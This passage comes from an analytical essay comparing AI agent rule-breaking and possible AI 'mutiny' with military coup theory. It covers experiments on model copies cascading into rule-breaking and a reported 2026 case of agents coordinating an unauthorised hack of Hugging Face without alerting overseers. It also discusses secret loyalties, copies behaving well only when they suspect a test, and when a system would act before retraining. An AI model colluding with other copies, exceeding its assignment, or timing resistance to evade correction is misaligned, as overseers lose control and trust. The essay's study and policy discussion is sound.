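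These results are very different from a mutiny. A copy that shared a quiz answer disobeyed an instruction, but it challenged nobody's authority and the prompt included no threat of punishment, so it never faced the officer's risk of being the only one to move. When the rule was in force, the groups larger than 16 contained only open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by the standards of late 2026.

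### Common cause and cascade

A copy may break the rule because its training and instructions make that choice obvious from the start, or because it has seen other copies do so. Tan and colleagues call the first reason "default salience" and the second "precedent". These correspond closely to a common cause and a cascade, respectively.

To tell a cascade from shared habits, the researchers measured how copies behaved in pairs and calculated what larger groups would do if each copy still acted independently. For groups of 4 to 16 copies, this prediction was typically within two percentage points of the observed result. Shared habits are therefore enough to explain the rise up to that size, without a cascade.

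The prediction was typically off by about seven points for groups of 64 and 128, and most models broke the rule more often than predicted. The best evidence of a cascade comes from Gemma, whose copies were more likely to share an answer if they had already seen many notes from others. The researchers then showed pairs of Gemma copies the notes left by a group of 64. This raised the share that passed on an answer from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large groups themselves. Each game still had only two copies, so the notes must have caused the increase. Historians of mutinies can't run this test, because they can't give one garrison the news from Kiel and keep it from an identical one.

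Gemma's copies seem to have been following others' example rather than returning a favour. In a further test, 19% shared when they saw no notes from others, 42% when the notes gave the answer they needed, and 65% when the notes answered a question they hadn't been asked.

The other models show that results can differ from predictions for several reasons. Some copies of Qwen3-8B gave up on the shared space after finding nothing there from anyone else, which rarely happened in large groups. Copies of Qwen3-14B became less likely to share as their group grew, and the researchers don't know why. Even in the largest groups, common cause explains most of the rule-breaking. For 128 copies of Qwen3-8B, the rate predicted from pairs was 75% and the measured rate was 87%. But the quiz had only four rounds, which left the copies little time to react to one another, so a longer task might allow a larger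 cascade.

Groups of models can also develop habits that none of them had at the start. Tan and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. In one, by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, models settled on shared naming conventions with no central coordinator. The other, by Flint and others, found that groups can drift together into behaviour their developers would not want.

### Mixed groups

Mixing models reduced the rule-breaking. Tan and colleagues combined Qwen3-8B and Gemma in 11 proportions and group sizes, and every mixture had a lower rate than the weighted average of the two models on their own.

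A mixed group of Qwen and Gemma copies matches less often because the two models tend to default to different choices. Two Qwen copies made the same opening choice 30% of the time and two Gemma copies 64% of the time, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy did so only about 5% of the time. If a group is half Qwen and half Gemma, two copies drawn at random are both Qwen a quarter of the time, both Gemma a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. They therefore match about 26% of the time, compared with an average of 47% for the two pure groups.

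Mixing helped less in larger groups. Evenly mixed groups fell below the average by 15 points with 4 copies, 11 with 8 and only 6 with 16. Each model's copies mostly matched one another, so they behaved like a smaller group of that model alone, and a group of eight is big enough to break the rule often. An organisation that runs thousands of copies from each of two suppliers might gain very little from having both. Different models also matched one another 52% of the time in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment when they were rewarded for it.

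### Do copies favour their own kind?

Soldiers from the same village may trust one another more than outsiders, but there is little sign of anything similar among copies of an AI model. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that their partner was an identical copy. This changed what the models wrote in their reasoning but raised their success rate at matching by less than two percentage points.

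Tan and colleagues found a larger effect in small groups. Telling each copy of Gemma that the others were copies of it, rather than just other instances of "the same agent", raised rule-breaking by 18 points in groups of four and 11 points in groups of eight. In groups of 16 or more, it made little or no difference.

The researchers also had three models rewrite the same notes in their own words, to see whether copies of a model responded most to that model's writing. On average they did not. All three models responded strongly to Gemma's version, so how a note was written mattered more than whether the reader's own model had written it.

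### The incidents of 2026

Outside experiments, AI agents have also shared information against their developers' wishes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days in July. Tan and colleagues report that other agents passed information to one another on a public wiki in May and June.

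One agent's reasoning in the July case looks like part of a cascade. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent recognised that the hack was outside its assignment but gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Its other reason was that the task was impossible, and other agents with the same task could have concluded that on their own. Investigators found that none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, but one agent's remark is not enough to establish how many were following the others and how many would have acted the same way alone.

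## Would AI systems under one command behave like soldiers?

The agents that hacked Hugging Face worked for a company, but armies use AI as well. The best-known military AI system in 2026, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets to US commanders. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. It helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly one every four minutes.

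Until this year, Maven also used Anthropic's model Claude, which The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes as supplying an additional reasoning layer. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool that uses AI agents.

People still make the final decision on strikes, at least formally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). But *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein similarly calls the time that operators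 have to review a target "exceedingly small".

The worst known error came on the first day of the war, when a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor writes that press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

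Maven's role is therefore closer to a staff officer's than to a battalion's. A mutiny of AI systems would matter more in an army that gave them weapons and let them act on their own. Such systems would behave like mutinous soldiers only if four things were true: they wanted something their commanders did not, each one's prospects depended on the others, each could see or predict what the others would do, and no loyal force outside the revolt could stop it.

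### Do the systems want something different?

Soldiers join an army with their own wants, such as regular pay, a safe return home or standing in their village. An AI model has none of these. Its aims come from training, and they can differ from its commanders' aims because the training went wrong or because the developer deliberately set limits.

The July hack is closer to a failure of training, but the agents were pursuing a task that people had given them. They were more like a unit that breaks the rules to take its objective than one that refuses to fight.

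The most public refusal of 2026 came from a company rather than a model. Anthropic deliberately limited the Pentagon's use of its models, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026).

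If a model did have an unwanted aim, every copy would probably have it, so the copies would share a cause more fully than mutineers usually do. In 1857 some sepoys cared far more about the cartridges than others did, and some men stayed loyal even when others in their regiment mutinied.

### What would a copy lose by failing?

The officer in the first example needed a 60% chance of success because he would lose 6 if the coup failed. If he lost nothing, his cut-off would be zero, and he would join whatever anyone else did. A copy that is indifferent to punishment is in this position. It has no coordination problem, so Singh's theory does not apply to it.

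A system with a long-term aim might still hold back, because its developers could retrain it after a failed attempt and end its chances for good. If success is worth the same to it now or later, and it expects a 40% chance of success if it waits, it would act now only if it thought its present chance was above 40%. Officers also wait for better odds, but this system would have no reason to wait if it expected a new model to replace it next month.

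The copies' prospects could depend on one another in a more practical way. One copy that stops work in an army running thousands achieves little, so a copy that wanted to change the outcome would need the others. It might or might not have to worry about what they would do.

### An army or a single actor?

The ten regiments rose one after another because their thresholds differed. Ten copies of an AI system in the same situation should have the same threshold, so a cascade would play little part. If the threshold is zero, they all move at once, and if it is higher, none of them goes first.

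In practice, copies read different messages and work on different tasks. This makes them like the officers in the global game, who all follow one rule but have different information. That model fits copies better than it fits an army of generals and lieutenants. Calling the copies a single actor goes too far, because two copies may each know only half of what one person would know after reading the same messages. In the target-collecting game, copies failed completely when they saw the same list in a different order.

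The similarity between copies of an AI model would make informers less reliable. If each officer independently has a 10% chance of reporting a plot, a plotter who approaches ten officers has a 35% chance that all of them will keep quiet. If there is a 10% chance that a model is the kind that reports plots, and all its copies behave alike, a plot has a 90% chance of staying secret whether it involves ten copies or ten thousand.

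None of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case alerted OpenAI, which looks like an example of this. If each had independently had even a 1% chance of doing so, the probability that none would was about one in 170,000. Some agents may not have known about the hack, which would make the true odds less extreme, but a human conspiracy of that size would almost certainly have leaked.

The similarity between copies of an AI system can also benefit their commander, because testing one copy gives evidence about all of them. An army can't learn whether a regiment is loyal by questioning one soldier.

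### Can each predict the others?

A soldier has to infer what his comrades will do from rumours, cheering or a red flag. A copy of an AI model may be able to predict what the other copies will do from its own inclination, because they all have the same weights. They would then not need a secret agreement.

But the commander controls most of what each copy sees, which no king or general could do with soldiers. He can put one copy through a thousand invented mutinies, record what it does and erase its memory of each one. While an officer may wonder whether a colleague who speaks of treason is testing him, a copy would have to wonder whether the whole rebellion was a test. A copy that suspects a test has reason to behave well, which protects the commander but makes his tests less informative.

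### Is there a loyal force outside?

Mutineers in Niger had to beat a presidential guard and its Russian allies. AI systems would face people who can alter or stop all of them from one place, whereas no government could have retrained the Bengal army overnight. Forethought's paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that autonomous weapons also have a hard-coded remote off-switch that works whatever the neural network has learned.

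An off-switch is only useful if commanders can do without the system it shuts down. The Pentagon had wanted to get rid of Claude since February. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), carrying a BBC report, said in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The change took about seven months, even though the government was determined to make it and the models were not resisting. In a war, commanders might tolerate a good deal of disobedience before they shut down a system they needed.

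The military can shut off a model more easily when it has a second supplier. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, though he worried that the model might fall behind its rivals, not that it might rebel. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the military's general AI portal offered models from three companies by the end of August.

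Mixing models resembles counterbalancing, but unlike a presidential guard, a rival model has no job or privileges to protect, so it would resist only if its training led it to. In the quiz experiment, mixing models reduced rule-breaking, but the reduction was smaller in larger groups.

The rival forces also have to be separate. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Running three companies' models on one platform protects an army from a fault in one model, but not from someone who takes over the platform.

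### Human staff as the waiting units

The people who could stop an AI system may not want to be the first to try. Suppose a targeting system seems to be ignoring a limit its commanders have set. An operator who halts it in the middle of a war loses 2 if nothing is wrong. If he lets it run and there is a problem, he loses only 1, because hundreds of colleagues let it run too. He will halt it only if he is more than 67% sure there is a problem. If the army held him personally responsible for letting it run, raising that loss from 1 to 6, he would halt it if he were more than 25% sure.

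As in Moscow in 1991, waiting helps whichever side can win without the people who wait. If operators waited, a system that runs until someone stops it would keep going, whereas one that needs a person's approval for each action would be stuck. Requiring approval is therefore a safeguard, but only if people sometimes withhold it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

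Staff might also rely on an AI system to tell them who is winning. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it. The adviser then tells all of them at once that the army broadly supports the coup and that it has already succeeded. The plotters would have made the coup's success seem certain without capturing a radio station. Each officer would read the message alone but know that his colleagues used the same adviser, so the message could be almost as public as a broadcast.

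The scenario is invented, and it leaves out how the plotters' opponents would respond. A president who appeared on television, as Erdoğan did, could show every officer that the adviser was wrong. The plotters would have a better chance in an army that had learned to trust the adviser more than what it saw on television.

### What if the systems never refuse?

Forethought worries more that AI systems would obey someone trying to seize power than that they would mutiny. Soldiers and officials can refuse to help with a coup, but a leader who replaced them with obedient AI would no longer need their consent. The paper explains the rarity of coups in mature democracies much as Singh might, by saying that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Plotters with an army of obedient machines could ignore those expectations.

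The paper names three risk factors.

| Risk factor | What it would allow | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | He replaces people who might refuse | AI follows the law, and several people share control of military systems |
| AI with secret loyalties | Systems that passed their tests obey a hidden master | Independent audits, tighter security and several suppliers |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | A few people can plan, hack or build weapons better than anyone else | Companies disclose what their models can do and share access to them |

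Secret loyalties could spread without many people knowing. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems, then order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, and eventually to the ones that run weapons. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, but expected this to become easier as AI took over more of the research.

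Some of the remedies are familiar from coup-proofing. Forethought proposes that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Each junior officer could command a small group of machines, so that a general would still need human subordinates. Alternatively, orders to a large group could require approval from several officials. A more speculative proposal would stop autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leave any domestic uprising to human troops. Those troops could still refuse orders, as soldiers did in Moscow and Madagascar, where their refusal decided the outcome.

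### Objections to the worry and the remedies

Coups have never needed very many willing people. About 600 soldiers were enough in Ghana in 1966, and Forethought acknowledges that a few battalions have often sufficed. Soldiers' refusal has also been an unreliable check on coups. Niger's army command endorsed the 2023 coup to avoid a fight, and most of the soldiers in these cases waited rather than refused. But even a small coup needs some people to act and many others to stand aside, and obedient machines could make both groups unnecessary.

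Obedience would also prevent some coups. A colonel's broadcast could not win over machines that took orders only from the lawful government. The danger would shift from officers who want to overthrow the government to a president who wants to stay in office illegally, or to whoever controls the software. A country would be safer only if it had more reason to fear its officers than to fear the president or whoever controls the software.

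The paper's scenarios assume AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and two of the three risk factors also assume that governments and armies use it throughout their organizations. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Maven, whose users still have to approve its recommendations, is far from an army that needs no soldiers.

The dispute over Claude tested one remedy, contracts that restrict what governments may do with AI. Forethought favours such contracts partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon got around this by finding other suppliers, whose deals appear to give it more control over how it uses their models, according to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

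The same article quotes Michael's argument that one company should not control the military's rules and policies. He has a point, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. But his argument doesn't help if the government itself is breaking the law, which is the case that worries Forethought.

Having several suppliers can make refusal less effective. Suppose the models of three suppliers would each refuse an unlawful order 80% of the time, independently of one another. If the commander needs all three to carry out the order, at least one refuses and stops him 99% of the time. If he can use whichever model obeys, he is stopped only when all three refuse, which happens 51% of the time, compared with 80% for a single supplier. Having several suppliers is a good defence against a plot by one of them, but it protects against a plot by the commander only if he needs them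 all.

### Two designs for refusal

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and wants it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Much like Forethought, Anthropic reasons that people who seized power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by replacing those others.

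The constitution also limits how Claude may refuse. Claude can object and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic wants these limits to hold even if the model has been stolen or the company's own leaders engage in extreme misconduct. In those cases, Claude should stop helping and become passive.

The proposals differ on reporting a plot, which falls between refusing and resisting. Forethought wants companies to set up AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to avoid reporting to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't yet trust the model's judgment enough and a mistake could do serious harm. The two positions are compatible if a company creates an official channel for such reports.

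Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

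Both companies therefore want models that people can stop. Microsoft's ranking is the clearer answer to an AI mutiny, because a model that puts human control first has no grounds for joining one. It is a less complete answer to a human coup, because a president and a parliament who give opposite orders are both human, and a model can't work out which to obey from the ranking alone. Anthropic asks the model to judge whether a use of power is legitimate, which covers this case but relies on the model judging correctly.

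### If they can refuse an unlawful order, can they refuse a lawful one?

Like soldiers, AI systems can refuse an order by mistake, because they have to judge it first and may judge wrongly. The 85 cavalrymen at Meerut refused the old type of cartridge, which they had used for years, because a rumour had made them suspicious. A false report can mislead an AI system in the same way, and the system may know less about the situation than a soldier on the spot. A system may also obey an order it should refuse. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems that a coup is legal.

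Even a very accurate system would often be wrong when it refused an order, because most orders are lawful. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it will refuse about 11, about ten of them by mistake. Commanders who saw this record would want a way to override the system, and a plotter could use the override too. A second officer or a judge could easily review 11 refusals in peacetime, but there might not be time to do so during an attack.

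Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order, about 50 refuse and the operation goes ahead. If a model misjudges 5% of lawful orders and all its copies agree, every copy refuses the same one order in 20, and those operations don't happen. The same is true of unlawful orders. An army in which half the soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd probably can't carry out the massacre. A model that recognises and refuses half of such orders would prevent every shot half the time and none the rest of the time. Anthropic's constitution notes that copies make highly correlated choices and that their mistakes compound.

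### Are refusing and seizing control separable?

Some mutinies suggest that refusing orders and seizing power are separate. The crews at Spithead won their pay rise and went back to work. In other cases, such as Mali in 2012 and Madagascar in 2025, refusal was the first step towards taking power.

Fear of punishment helped to push the Kiel sailors from refusal to revolt, because they were safe only if the old authorities fell. An AI system that accepted shutdown and retraining would not have this reason to go further. In this respect, its refusal could be less dangerous than a soldier's, provided its training had worked. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did hold back in the quiz experiment when a rule forbade sharing, but this is weak evidence of how they would behave in a constitutional crisis.

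Refusal can still decide who governs. The troops who did not storm the Russian parliament in 1991 took nothing for themselves, yet the government they were supposed to defend collapsed. If every AI system in an army stopped work during a coup, the side that depended on them least would gain, whatever the systems' aims. Anthropic's constitution addresses a version of this problem. It warns that a model could use refusal as leverage, and it asks Claude to aim at not taking part rather than at steering the outcome. Even if Claude does so, its refusal could still help one side.

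Accepting correction is also risky. If a model never resists retraining, plotters who control the training can remove its refusals and then give the order again. Soldiers are harder to change, which is one reason their refusal has sometimes worked. Forethought proposes making it difficult for one person to carry out such changes in secret. Several people would have to review the training code, and developers would store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places so that anyone could later check whether the weights had changed. These measures would again make plotters depend on other people, who could refuse, report them or wait to see who wins.
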